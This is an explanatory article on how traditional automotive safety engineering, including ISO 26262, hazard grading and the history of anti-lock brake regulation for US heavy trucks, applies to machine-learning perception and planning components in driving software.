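# Applying traditional automotive safety engineering to machine-learning driving software

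## What do engineers mean by a validated safety component?

Automotive safety engineering is the practice of showing that faults in a vehicle's systems do not expose people to unreasonable risk, both before the vehicle goes on sale and while it is in use. The main reference for electrical and electronic systems is ISO 26262, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. According to the vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the second edition, the standard adapts IEC 61508, an older cross-industry standard, to road vehicles and follows a product from development through production and service to decommissioning. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

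An anti-lock braking system (ABS) is a controller that briefly releases brake pressure when a wheel is about to stop turning, so the car can still steer. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In driving, it may handle perception (finding the cars, people and lanes in the sensor data), prediction (estimating where the cars and people will go next) or planning (choosing a path). A single end-to-end model may instead turn sensor data directly into a path or control commands.

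### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a component by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification was right for the road. A component can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if an ABS specification requires the controller to release pressure whenever a braked wheel begins to lock, engineers can verify that on a test bench. But on loose snow or sand, a locked wheel may stop the car sooner than a rolling one, so some ABS designs detect these surfaces and let the wheel lock. A controller without that exception could meet its specification and still take too long to stop the car on a snowy road.

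ISO 26262 accounts for this kind of mistake. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the engineering-software vendor Ansys, defines safety validation as assurance that the safety goals "are sufficient and have been achieved". Its definition of failure includes a part not doing what the situation requires, even if the specification never mentioned that requirement. So when engineers call a safety component validated, they claim to have evidence that the part does what they specified and that what they specified is enough.

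### Hazards, risks and two kinds of failure

A hazard is a potential source of physical harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Loss of braking is a hazard in every car, but the risk depends on how often it happens and what the car hits. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunction. The concept-phase volume of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) excludes a system's nominal performance from its scope, so it does not cover, for example, a camera that works as built but cannot see through fog. A separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers such cases.

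Malfunctions come from either random hardware failures or systematic failures. A random hardware failure is physical, such as a broken wire, and happens at an unpredictable time but at a measurable rate. Engineers often state this rate in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture, maintenance or, for a learned component, training, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur.

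| | In the brakes | In driving software |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | A wheel speed sensor develops an internal short circuit and reports the wrong speed | A memory chip corrupts a stored value, and the software calculates with a wrong number |
| Systematic failure | Designers give the sensor's messages too low a priority on the car's data network, so wheel speeds reach the controller late | The training pictures include almost nobody in a wheelchair, and the detector overlooks wheelchair users |

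Both brake examples come from *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study by the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center for NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Either fault can make the ABS keep releasing pressure at a wheel that has already stopped slipping, but the remedies differ. A manufacturer can reduce the rate of short circuits with better parts, or fit a second sensor that is unlikely to fail in the same hour. A backup part doesn't fix a badly chosen message priority, because every car of that design leaves the factory with the same fault.

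Software does not wear out, so any failure caused by the program or trained model, rather than by the chips it runs on, is systematic. Safety methods based on measured hardware failure rates are of little use for such failures. Engineers have relied mostly on a disciplined development process to address them.

### From hazard to test

Engineers draw that process as a V. The left arm runs down from hazards to safety goals, requirements and a design, with more detail at each step. The right arm runs back up through tests, each of which checks the product against the specification at the same level on the left. Becker and colleagues worked through the upper left of the V for a generic hydraulic brake with ABS, traction control and stability control, and sketched tests for it. They did this only on paper, but their work shows each step from hazards to tests.

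Take an unwanted loss of brake pressure: the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow. Becker and colleagues recorded this as one of nine vehicle-level hazards. The next task is to decide how much effort the hazard deserves, and ISO 26262 expresses the answer as an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Below A stands QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control will do. Three ratings determine the level:

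- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0, practically never, to E4, high probability. It measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and not how often the failure occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It concerns what the driver and other people on the scene can do to avoid the harm.

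For loss of braking, Becker and colleagues considered a driver braking hard at 40 to 100 km/h, in heavy traffic, on a good road with moderate bends. A collision at that speed can kill, so it is rated S3. They judged that the situation could take up more than a tenth of driving time (E4) and that a driver without brakes could do little (C3). The standard's table assigns grade D to this combination of ratings.

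Every grade in the table matches the sum of the three class numbers: ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything less gives QM. Loss of braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so its grade is D. If drivers could easily cope without brakes (C1), the sum would fall to eight and the grade to B. If they could not cope but the situation hardly ever arose (E1), the sum would be seven and the grade A. A failure that can kill may therefore still receive a low grade if the dangerous situation is rare or the driver can easily cope.

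These ratings depend heavily on judgement. In another worked example from the same study, heavy braking during an evasive manoeuvre rates only E2 because drivers seldom do it, and it is debatable whether hard braking in traffic belongs two classes higher. The analysts also disagreed about unintended acceleration, with one choosing C2 and another C3 for the same stretch of fast, busy road. Under the standard, analysts keep the worst grade that any situation produces for a hazard, which limits the effect of these judgements. Becker and colleagues drew up 201 situations for this purpose.

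The hazard is then restated as a safety goal with the same grade. In this case, the goal is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions, at ASIL D. The team used several methods to find what could violate the goal, including a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each part can fail and what follows. Their FMEA covered 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults across the brake system and neighbouring systems. The team derived 198 requirements from the analyses, including 91 for the electronic control module. One requires periodic checks of the ABS function. Another requires that if one of two duplicated parts loses its power supply, the other keeps its own.

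The grade also affects how the maker has to build the part. For software architecture, ISO 26262 highly recommends graceful degradation (shedding functions in an orderly way after a fault) at levels C and D, and independent parallel redundancy at level D.

Becker and colleagues left the next step, design, to manufacturers, but they outlined specific tests for the far side of the V. A driver brakes hard at 100 to 130 km/h while engineers inject faults by short-circuiting a wheel speed sensor, swapping the left and right sensor connections, or sending a false command that opens the pressure-release valves. To pass, the system has to detect the fault, still provide enough braking, warn the driver and enter a safe state. That may mean switching off ABS alone, or switching off all the electronic functions and leaving the driver with only the mechanical brake.

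A sceptical inspector can follow this chain in either direction. Each test checks a requirement, each requirement addresses a possible fault, and each fault is listed because it could lead to a named hazard.

### What training changes

A learned component is developed differently. To make a pedestrian detector, people label many camera images, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its answers mostly match the labels. Borg, Englund and colleagues noted in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review written with Swedish vehicle makers, that an advanced network of the time might have hundreds of millions of weights. Nobody writes down the rule the finished model uses to tell a person from a lamp post.

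Developers test the trained detector on pictures they kept out of training. If it gets 20 of 10,000 such pictures wrong, its test error is 0.2 per cent. Testing it on the training pictures would make it look more accurate than it is, because it may have fitted accidental details found only in those pictures, a fault known as overfitting.

Even a properly measured test error is only an estimate, and it applies to the road only to the extent that the road resembles the test pictures. Engineers call a difference between the two distribution shift. For example, a detector trained and tested on dry summer streets may encounter snow for the first time, or a new kind of electric scooter may become popular in the city where the car drives. The model may then be wrong far more often than it was in testing, even though nothing in the car has broken.

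In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) identified four traits of learned components that matter for a safety argument: opacity, an expected error rate, dependence on a training set, and instability under retraining. They reached the list by reasoning about how such models are made, not by measuring failures in vehicles.

Opacity means that an assessor who inspects a model sees numbers but no readable logic. Some models are more opaque than others. Salay and colleagues contrast neural networks with a weather model that a person can follow because it is built from named quantities such as temperature and type of precipitation. The models that perform best tend to be hard to read, and an assessor who cannot follow a model's reasoning has to rely more on tests.

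Developers release a machine-learning component knowing it will sometimes be wrong. If a brake controller misreads one stop in five hundred, an engineer treats this as a defect and looks for its cause, whereas a developer whose detector misses one pedestrian image in five hundred records this as its test error. A low average error rate also does little to show that the component is safe, because errors may cluster in dangerous situations, and each car encounters a finite set of situations that may differ from the average.

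The V model starts from the assumption that engineers can fully specify what a component should do and then check each refinement against that specification. In machine learning, a training set replaces part of the specification, and no training set is complete. It is most likely to have too few examples of rare and dangerous situations. Salay and colleagues point out that training cannot serve as verification either, because it produces a model that fits its examples by construction, within the limits of the model and the algorithm.

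Engineers could write the missing specification for some functions, but Salay and colleagues doubt that they could for perception. Their example is recognising pedestrians, which people do easily but cannot reduce to a complete set of rules. Partial rules are possible, such as one that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, which would remove some false alarms. The difficulty may therefore lie in the task as much as in machine learning, since a programmer writing the software by hand would lack the same specification.

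Instability under retraining refers to differences between versions of a model. A model whose weights stay fixed does not change while the car is driving. When developers add images to correct a weakness and train again, the new model may be very different internally even where its behaviour looks much the same. It can differ even if the training set has not changed, because training may settle on another of many possible solutions. An engineer who replaces one valve in a brake can usually tell which earlier tests still apply. This is much harder to tell after retraining, so earlier safety assessments lose some of their value.

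Brakes do not meet the assumptions of the V perfectly either. Becker and colleagues say their list of brake malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on the analysts' judgement, and the snow-covered road shows that a brake specification can be incomplete. But a brake controller has few inputs and a purpose that can be stated in one sentence, so engineers can meet the assumptions closely enough for the process to work. A learned component meets them less closely, and how much less depends on the method. The older methods assume a specification, a finite list of failures and a stable product, so each has to be examined to see whether it still works when these assumptions weaken.

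## How did anti-lock brakes come to be trusted?

A brake controller meets the assumptions of the V model about as well as any electronic part of a vehicle, yet the first anti-lock systems on American trucks failed in service. A federal standard made them necessary in practice from 1975, a court struck down that part of the standard in 1978, and a new rule did not follow until 1995. By then the technology had improved, and the new rule was based on years of records from working trucks, evidence that the first rule had almost entirely lacked.

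### Slip and the control loop

A tyre produces braking force only when it turns a little more slowly than the road passes beneath it. Engineers call this difference slip and express it as a fraction of the vehicle's speed:

slip = (vehicle speed − wheel speed) / vehicle speed

Wheel speed here means the speed at which the wheel would carry the vehicle if it rolled freely. If a truck travels at 20 metres per second and one wheel has a speed of 17 metres per second, its slip is 3/20, or 15 per cent. Slip is about zero for a freely rolling wheel and 100 per cent for a locked one.

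The technical appendix to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), the rule that finally required ABS on American heavy vehicles, explains how braking force depends on wheel slip. The force climbs steeply as slip rises from zero, peaks at about 10 to 20 per cent slip and then falls. Beyond the peak the whole contact patch slides, and any further braking effort quickly locks the wheel. On a wet road the peak is lower and the drop after it is larger.

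Locking reduces a tyre's sideways grip even more. In an example from NHTSA, a vehicle brakes in a bend with 20 per cent slip at the front tyres and locked wheels at the rear. The sideways force a tyre can produce, as a fraction of the load on it, drops from 0.55 to 0.25 at the front and from 0.45 to 0.03 at the rear. The front then has about eight times the sideways grip of the rear, and the vehicle spins. On a tractor pulling a trailer, locked drive wheels cause a jackknife, in which the tractor swings round towards the trailer, usually too fast for the driver to correct.

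ABS therefore has to keep slip near the peak, and it has to do so without a direct measurement of the vehicle's speed. A sensor reports how fast each monitored wheel is turning, and an electronic control unit estimates the vehicle's speed from all of them. In one manufacturer's system, a hard stop goes as follows:

1. The driver brakes hard, and a wheel slows faster than any vehicle physically could. The control unit stops treating that wheel's speed as the vehicle's speed and lowers its estimate at a rate that engineers have determined by experiment.
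2. The wheel's deceleration passes a set threshold, a sign that slip has gone beyond the peak. The unit signals a valve to release brake pressure.
3. When the deceleration falls back below the threshold, the unit holds the pressure steady for a short time. Normally the wheel speeds up again. If it does not, as can happen on ice, the unit releases more pressure.
4. The wheel's acceleration rises and then falls off, which indicates that slip has returned to the safe side of the peak. The unit raises the pressure quickly at first and then in small steps, until the wheel starts to lock and the cycle begins again.

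The unit adjusts the timing of each cycle according to how the wheel responded to the previous one. In a test on ice with a lightly loaded tractor, a wheel locked about 0.04 seconds after the brakes came on, then took 0.20 to 0.34 seconds to return to the tractor's speed. Each cycle lasted about three quarters of a second. On a road with good grip, ABS may need close to ten cycles a second. ABS can restore the pressure it has released, but it never applies more than the driver has requested with the pedal.

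### Failing back to ordinary brakes

A driver may not need ABS for months. Strait-Stop, a company with a rival device, noted that the ABS on tractors in a government study activated only about once every 9,000 miles (14,600 kilometres). The company meant this as a criticism, but such rare use is also why an anti-lock system has to test itself. Without a self-test, a driver might discover a fault only in an emergency.

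When the driver switches on the ignition, a warning lamp lights up while the control unit runs its checks. It goes out unless the unit finds a fault. Some faults don't show up in a parked truck. A wheel sensor, for example, produces no usable signal below about 8 to 10 mph (13 to 16 km/h), so a broken sensor looks the same as a working one until then. The 1995 rule therefore requires the system to store a fault when the driver turns off the ignition and show it again at the next start, so that a relief driver or roadside inspector can see it. Truck operators asked for a switch to turn off the lamp, which they found distracting at night. NHTSA refused because a driver could then forget or hide a fault.

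After a fault, ABS stops intervening and the driver still has the ordinary brakes. The same happens when the voltage falls below about 7 to 10 volts, because the control unit shuts down until the power returns. The rule also prohibits a fault in the system's signals from making the ordinary brakes slower to apply or release.

The requirement on brake timing does not cover mechanical faults such as a sticking valve, because NHTSA thought a broader requirement might be impracticable. But the ABS valve controls the air that reaches the brake, so a stuck valve can weaken ordinary braking too, even after the electronics are switched off.

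### The failed start of 1975

Standard 121, the federal standard for air brakes, took effect for trucks and buses in March 1975 and for trailers the same year. It required a truck travelling at 60 mph (97 km/h) to stop within a set distance, inside a 12-foot (3.7-metre) lane, without locking any wheel for more than a moment. The regulator set the distance at 245 feet (75 metres) in 1971 and, after several revisions, relaxed it to 293 feet (89 metres) by March 1976. The standard did not explicitly require ABS, but most manufacturers said they could not meet these conditions without it.

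Many trucks also needed much stronger front brakes to stop in time, which made it less safe to fall back on ordinary braking when ABS failed. The driver then had more powerful brakes than older trucks had, and nothing to stop them from locking the front wheels. The truck might also pull to one side. General Motors warned the regulator in writing that a failed anti-lock system could lead to a complete loss of control.

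Paccar, which builds Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, and two trade associations challenged the standard in court. *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the appeals court's opinion by Ely, describes what happened when mass production began. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Relay valves failed. Some warning lamps stayed dark when the system was not working, while others flashed continuously, and drivers or fleet managers sometimes disconnected the flashing ones. The bus company Greyhound disconnected the anti-lock devices on its new buses when they arrived.

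Radio interference was the most alarming problem because it could make the brakes fail without warning. NHTSA later explained that stray signals made ABS cycle continuously while the driver was braking, which vented the air pressure that the brakes needed. A fault in the electronics therefore disabled the ordinary brakes too. By the autumn of 1975, manufacturers had reported eight safety-related defects in the new brake and anti-lock systems, and recalls were under way.

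Problems with buses led the regulator to suspend their stopping requirement from January 1976. The U.S. Department of Transportation (1978) blamed the erratic behaviour of an electronic anti-lock system, the only one available for buses at first. The regulator restored the requirement two years later, after a new General Motors system had been tested for more than 2.3 million miles on intercity and city buses.

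Nobody knew how many of the anti-lock units on trucks and trailers were working. Consolidated Freightways, a haulage company, testified in October 1975 that 65 per cent of the devices in a spot check of its trailers had malfunctioned. Its March 1976 survey found malfunctioning devices on 48 per cent of trailers. General Motors reported that 59 per cent of devices in its own check were not working, but Ely's source for this figure is a letter of April 1974, so the check came before the standard took effect.

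Ely cautioned that the absolute number of vehicles behind these percentages was "quite small". The percentages are too weak to give a failure rate for the country's trucks, but they gave the regulator a reason to look further, especially as manufacturers had told it that truck users did not always report faults. General Motors found its 59 per cent even though it had instructed users to report defects.

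The regulator had little evidence of its own. In 1974 it cited millions of axle-miles of anti-lock operation, a malfunction rate comparable to that of other equipment, and no highway accidents attributable to the device. But a lack of reported accidents is weak evidence about a device that matters only in rare emergencies, because a broken unit can travel a long way without causing an accident. Between June and September 1975 the regulator tested three tractor-trailers built to the standard. At a hearing in July 1976, its lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing since the standard took effect. Its only earlier reliability testing came from a study that did not include stops at the higher speeds.

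The court ruled in April 1978 that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect". It accepted the aim of shorter, more stable stops and noted that nobody disputed the value of perfected ABS. But it struck down the stopping distances from 60 mph, so manufacturers no longer needed ABS to meet the standard. To require ABS again, the regulator would first have to produce convincing data on the reliability and safety of vehicles in use.

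The court had no count of crashes caused by ABS either, so it inferred the danger from malfunctions, recalls and testimony, much of it from companies that opposed the standard. NHTSA later wrote that most of the "phantom failures" reported with early systems were never fully explained or traced to ABS. The case against the early systems was therefore that nobody had shown them to be safe, and the court put the burden of proof on the regulator. After the ruling, American manufacturers stopped developing ABS for heavy vehicles. One of them, A-C Sparkplug, went from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984.

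### Counting failures on working trucks

Development continued in Europe, where Bosch introduced a digital anti-lock system for cars in 1978. By 1987 enough European trucks had ABS for the American regulator to study their record. The regulator estimated one to two component failures per 1,000 vehicles a month, based on its interviews with fleets and on surveys by ABS and vehicle manufacturers.

NHTSA then ran its own study, which followed 200 tractors with ABS, 40 from each of five suppliers, and compared their maintenance with that of 88 tractors without it. Study staff checked at least once a month that each system was working. They also collected repair records, interviewed drivers and mechanics, and fitted recorders to the vehicles. The tractors with ABS covered 39.8 million miles (64 million kilometres) during the two years in which the study measured reliability.

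From the European data, the researchers had predicted 4 to 20 malfunctions. They found 19 failed components, which NHTSA described as within the predicted range. But the European rate of one to two failures per 1,000 vehicle-months implies 4.8 to 9.6 failures for 200 tractors over 24 months, or 4,800 vehicle-months. NHTSA gives no calculation that explains the upper limit of 20.

The 19 failures amount to about four per 1,000 vehicles a month, twice the upper end of the European estimate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if failures were independent and occurred at the highest European rate, a study of this size would have less than a 1% chance of producing at least 19. Closer monitoring may account for some of the difference, since the European figure came partly from interviews and manufacturers' surveys. Even so, the American result doesn't confirm the European rate as closely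 as the prediction suggests.

The number 19 also depends on a narrow definition of failure. It covers the major components that mechanics replaced, and leaves out bulbs and fuses, repairs, adjustments and false alarms. The same 4,800 vehicle-months give very different rates under other definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Number in two years | Rate per 1,000 vehicles a month |
|---|---:|---:|
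| Any in-service ABS problem that needed attention | 421 | 88 |
| A repair or replacement of any part | 100 | 21 |
| Replacement of a major component | 19 | 4 |
| An ABS malfunction that reduced braking | 1 | 0.2 |

The first row shows that mechanics often had to look at the ABS. Sixty-three per cent of the tractors needed some attention to their ABS because of ordinary service. Many of the problems were warnings for which no one could find a fault. Eighty-eight tractors produced 290 of these warnings, and two tractors accounted for 66 of them. One supplier's system produced 61 per cent of the total. That supplier and another later modified their systems to reduce false warnings.

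The incident in the last row matters most for safety. A defective coating on a valve part weakened the brakes on two of a vehicle's five axles. The driver kept control and stopped, but over a longer distance than usual. The supplier changed the design, fitted the improved part to its other units in the study, and later decided not to produce the system. In the other 420 incidents, the tractor still had its ordinary brakes.

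The tractors' ordinary brakes needed more work of a potentially serious kind than the ABS did. During the same period, mechanics made 580 repairs or replacements to brake parts unrelated to ABS, such as leaking valves and worn air hoses. NHTSA used this comparison to argue that ABS added little to the risk truck drivers already faced from their brakes.

The American Trucking Associations, one of the groups that had won the 1978 case, disputed that the study represented normal use. One of its members had recorded six to thirteen times as many repairs as the study. The delivery company UPS said the warning lamp was already on in 40 per cent of a sample of its new vehicles when they arrived from the factory. NHTSA suggested that the members were counting adjustments as repairs, but this was a guess, because it had not seen the records behind the higher repair figure.

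The study recorded many installation faults, which it counted separately from the 421 incidents in service. Mechanics had to rewire the warning lamps on 23 tractors and move valves that were in the way of the driveshaft on 12 others. NHTSA attributed many of these faults to the installations being prototypes and expected fewer in mass production. That was reasonable, but the 1975 systems had run into trouble in mass production.

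ABS needed maintenance to keep working. At the end of the five-year programme, it still worked on 97 per cent of the original tractors in the 13 fleets that had kept maintaining it. In three fleets that had stopped, it no longer worked on two thirds of the tractors. Cost does not explain why a fleet would stop, since parts and labour came to less than a twentieth of a cent per mile, compared with about $1.38 to $1.54 per mile to run a truck with its driver.

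The fleet study dealt with reliability and upkeep. The regulator relied on other evidence, including track tests and crash records, to assess the benefits of ABS. Every straight stop with ABS from 60 mph on dry concrete was stable. ABS shortened stopping distances by as much as 47 per cent for a tractor without a trailer and 29 per cent for one with an empty trailer, but only 4 per cent for a fully loaded vehicle. Truck brakes have to be strong enough for a full load, so they lock the wheels most easily when the truck is empty.

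NHTSA also estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of crashes involving heavy tractors, with or without trailers, included a jackknife or another loss of control caused by braking. This estimate covers all the crashes that ABS was meant to prevent, and ABS would prevent only some of them.

### One definition and one test

The regulator now had evidence that ABS was reliable enough to require, but it still had to write a requirement that manufacturers could check. Standard 121 had set the required result and left the design open, which led to trouble in 1975, partly because of the tests. It specified the grip of the test surface by a skid number, which describes the friction of a sliding tyre. Ely found that the number was based on a tyre that nobody made any more, and that a surface's grip changed with time and use. To be sure of passing the official test, a manufacturer would have had to design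 its trucks to stop on a more slippery surface than the standard required.

NHTSA considered basing the new rule on driving tests alone, but rejected this approach because of its cost and because stopping distances on slippery surfaces did not correspond well to measured grip. To show that a truck would stay under control, the tests would have had to cover different loads, speeds and rates of braking on dry, wet and icy roads, as well as on roads with more grip under one side of the truck than the other. Each test would also have needed a maximum stopping distance, because a manufacturer could otherwise keep the wheels from locking by fitting weak brakes.

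The rule defines an anti-lock braking system (ABS) by how it works. The system must control wheel slip automatically by sensing how fast the wheels are turning, sending that information to a device that works out a response, and adjusting the braking force. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system measures the result of its own action and corrects it. The rule does not prescribe particular sensors, valves or software.

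Several small companies objected that the definition excluded their products, which pulsed the brakes at a fixed rate. NHTSA replied that a fixed rate could not suit every surface. On ice, a locked wheel may need a third of a second or more to regain speed, and a device that pulses several times a second would apply the brake again before the wheel had recovered. A device with pulses gentle enough for ice would stop a truck too slowly on a dry road. NHTSA had not tested all of these products. It relied on an engineering argument, which it could make because the behaviour of a braked wheel is well understood.

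Trade International Corporation, another company that opposed the definition, had a better objection. It described a system that measured the speed of every wheel and then braked the faster wheels harder. This system would fit the definition, but as soon as one wheel locked, it would lock all the others. NHTSA dismissed the example as silly because no manufacturer would have a reason to build one. It added that manufacturers had to meet stopping-distance requirements and could face action over safety defects. Still, meeting the definition did not by itself guarantee good control.

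The rule adds one driving test for tractors. The driver enters a wet curve with a radius of 500 feet (152 metres) and applies the brakes fully. The tractor has to stay in a 12-foot lane for three consecutive stops when loaded and three when empty. The test surface is about as slippery as a typical low-grip road. The rule now specifies the surface by the peak friction of a rolling tyre, which is a more relevant measure when the wheels are not supposed to lock.

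Small changes in the surface do not affect this test much. The test speed is 30 mph (48 km/h) or 75 per cent of the highest speed at which the tractor can get round the curve without braking, whichever is lower. If the surface is so slippery that this highest speed drops below 40 mph, the test speed drops too. The test also does not measure stopping distance. The regulator and an industry group had already tried the procedure on tractors and found it safe and repeatable.

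Trailers, buses and other trucks needed ABS but did not have to pass the curve test. The regulator had not run the test on enough of these vehicles and was concerned that those with a high centre of gravity might roll over. The requirement to fit ABS took effect for tractors in March 1997, for trailers and other air-braked vehicles a year later, and for heavy vehicles with hydraulic brakes in March 1999.

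### Why the evidence was enough

Anti-lock brakes came to be trusted partly because wheel speed is easy to measure and informative. Whether a wheel locks depends on the road, the load, the way weight shifts during braking and the condition of the brake linings. NHTSA noted that a system might not be able to sense all of these separately, but wheel speed reflects their combined effect. ABS can therefore detect within a fraction of a second that it has released too little pressure, and engineers on a test track can check the same signal. A pedestrian detector has no comparable signal showing that it has just failed to detect someone.

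ABS also has a narrow job. It can reduce and then restore braking that the driver has asked for, so it can do harm mainly by releasing too much pressure or too little. The list of hazards is therefore short, but it includes loss of braking, as the radio interference of the 1970s showed.

The third advantage was a safe state, which was the biggest difference between the two generations. Many trucks of 1975 had aggressive front brakes that were unsafe without ABS. The later rule did not require such brakes, so when ABS failed on a 1995 truck, the driver lost its benefit but faced no new danger and was still driving an ordinary truck.

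Finally, the fleet study could count failures across batches of 40 similar systems. When one unit had a defective valve, the supplier could correct that part in all the others. Engineers' "proven in use" argument, that a component is safe because identical units have a long and good field record, depends on this kind of similarity.

The safe state also determined how reliable ABS had to be. The regulator could accept 421 problems in two years across the 200 tractors because only one problem weakened the brakes. If a vehicle is safe only while a part keeps working, most of that part's failures belong in the last row of the table, and a record like the tractors' would rule the part out.

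## Which ISO 26262 methods still work on a trained model?

ISO 26262 treats electronics and software differently. Under the standard, the manufacturer of an ABS controller calculates how often the electronics will fail. It doesn't calculate a failure rate for the controller's program, but has to show that its engineers wrote and checked the program with enough care. A trained model counts as software, so it comes under rules drafted with hand-written programs in mind.

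### A failure rate for the chips, a process for the program

The electronics' failure rate must not exceed 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures per hour) at ASIL D, the strictest grade, or 100 FIT at grades B and C, according to a table from the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020). In the newer edition of the standard, the figure is an average over the product's operational lifetime, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) explains.

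Engineers calculate the figure from historical failure rates for individual parts. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) works through a warning-lamp circuit with a life of 9,500 hours, which is typical for a car. The circuit fails if a resistor breaks, if a capacitor short-circuits, or if both of its lamps burn out. If we invent rates of 2 FIT for the resistor, 3 FIT for the capacitor and 500 FIT for each lamp, then each lamp has a 0.00475 chance of burning out during the car's life. If the lamps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.00475², or about 0.000023, which averages out at 2.4 FIT. The whole circuit's rate is then 7.4 FIT, which would satisfy even ASIL D, although each lamp's rate is fifty times the limit.

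ASIL D also requires that at least 99 per cent of the failure rate come from faults that cannot cause danger on their own. The design must reveal or control at least 90 per cent of the faults that could otherwise stay hidden until a second one occurs, and the ABS self-test helps meet this requirement.

This arithmetic leaves out the program because the standard excludes systematic failures from it. For software, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, the standard relies instead on the principle that development with the rigour required by the software's ASIL reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Some required methods, such as rules for writing clear code, prevent faults. Verification and testing find faults so that engineers can repair them, and fault-tolerant designs keep the remaining faults from causing harm.

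Other industries also avoid estimating the probability of software failure. In a report for NHTSA, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards and concluded that severity alone can serve as the measure of software risk, much as it does in the aviation standard DO-178C.

So a manufacturer does not have to prove a failure rate for its ABS program either. The 19 failures in the American fleet study were replaced components, so they provide little information about errors in the code. The standard's exclusion of nominal performance also applies to brakes, which the hardware volume (ISO, 2011) gives as an example.

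ISO 26262's software rules fit a trained model badly. Salay and Czarnecki point out that these rules treat every failed test as serious, whatever the ASIL, because programmers can correct any error on a known input. The standard allows electronics a low failure rate because nobody can eliminate random failures. A pedestrian detector is expected to fail some tests, so it breaks the software rule.

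A failure budget like the one for chips doesn't suit the detector. The lamp calculation works because the two lamps fail independently, but every car with the same model shares its systematic failures.

### The audits of 2017 and 2018

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki made the first systematic count of the ISO 26262 techniques that still apply to a trained model. They found 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 for individual units of software and 41 for the architecture that connects them. They assumed that a model would replace only single units, inside an architecture that people had programmed, and sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three classes.

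Techniques that treat the unit as a black box work unchanged. In boundary value analysis, for example, testers choose inputs at the edges of the permitted range, such as a pedestrian at the greatest distance at which the detector has to work. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, colleagues read a program step by step, which they cannot do with a list of weights. The rest apply only to code. One is a rule against using the same variable name for two purposes, which has no equivalent in a neural network.

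The audit classed about 40 per cent of the techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, as inapplicable. The usable ones included many that the standard highly recommends, but mostly for the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, read the same audit as showing that 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit techniques apply directly or after adaptation. That is more favourable than the 40 per cent suggests, and the shares vary a good deal between ASILs. More importantly, they noted that the audit did not assess how well the techniques would find the faults of a trained model.

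A year later Salay and Czarnecki went through the software volume requirement by requirement. They counted 83 methods, because they included eight coding guidelines that the earlier total seems to omit. The unit-level total remained 34:

| Unit-level methods | Number | Use on a trained model |
|---|---:|---|
| Notations for describing a design | 4 | Developers already use all four, though without agreed standards |
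| Design principles, such as avoiding recursion | 10 | Poor fit, because they concern conventional programming languages |
| Verification, such as inspection or formal proof | 8 | Manual review needs a readable model; most other methods need new tools |
| Types of unit test | 5 | Two apply directly, two need adapting or a partial specification, one does not apply |
| Ways of choosing test cases | 4 | Apply as far as a specification exists |
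| Structural coverage measures | 3 | Most models need substitutes |

The ten design principles make up 29 per cent of the list, so they probably account for most of the inapplicable 40 per cent. Losing some of them does no harm. For example, a rule that limits the use of pointers prevents a mistake that nobody can make in a set of weights. But several of the principles also keep a program readable, and Salay and Czarnecki found no accepted principles that do the same for a model. The 2017 audit therefore recommended that the standard specify required techniques by their purpose, such as making software clearer, and leave the details open. This would also help programmers who use less conventional languages.

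Counting methods treats a minor naming rule as equal to a formal proof. Salay and Czarnecki reduced this problem, though they did not remove it, by giving a method a weight of 1 where the standard recommends it and 2 where it highly recommends it:

score = total weight of the methods that remain usable / total weight of all the methods

Each score is an average across the ASILs. If engineers can read the model but have no specification, the score is 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. If they have a specification but cannot read the model, the score is 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A pedestrian detector built from a deep neural network has both problems. Only methods that work despite both count towards its scores, so they can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

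Borg and colleagues found a similar view among Swedish automotive experts, who agreed in workshops that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They singled out the clauses on code inspection and structural coverage. They also pointed to a precedent for exceptions, since the standard already waives some requirements for software generated from design models.

The proposed changes mostly keep ISO 26262 and add to it. Radlak and colleagues propose that developers produce every document the standard calls for, or argue why one is unnecessary, and consider machine learning from the hazard analysis onwards. *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (Serna, Diemert and colleagues, 2020) matches published techniques to the phases of the V-model because developers had so little guidance. ISO later issued a separate specification for artificial intelligence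 in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

### How much of "recognise a pedestrian" can engineers specify?

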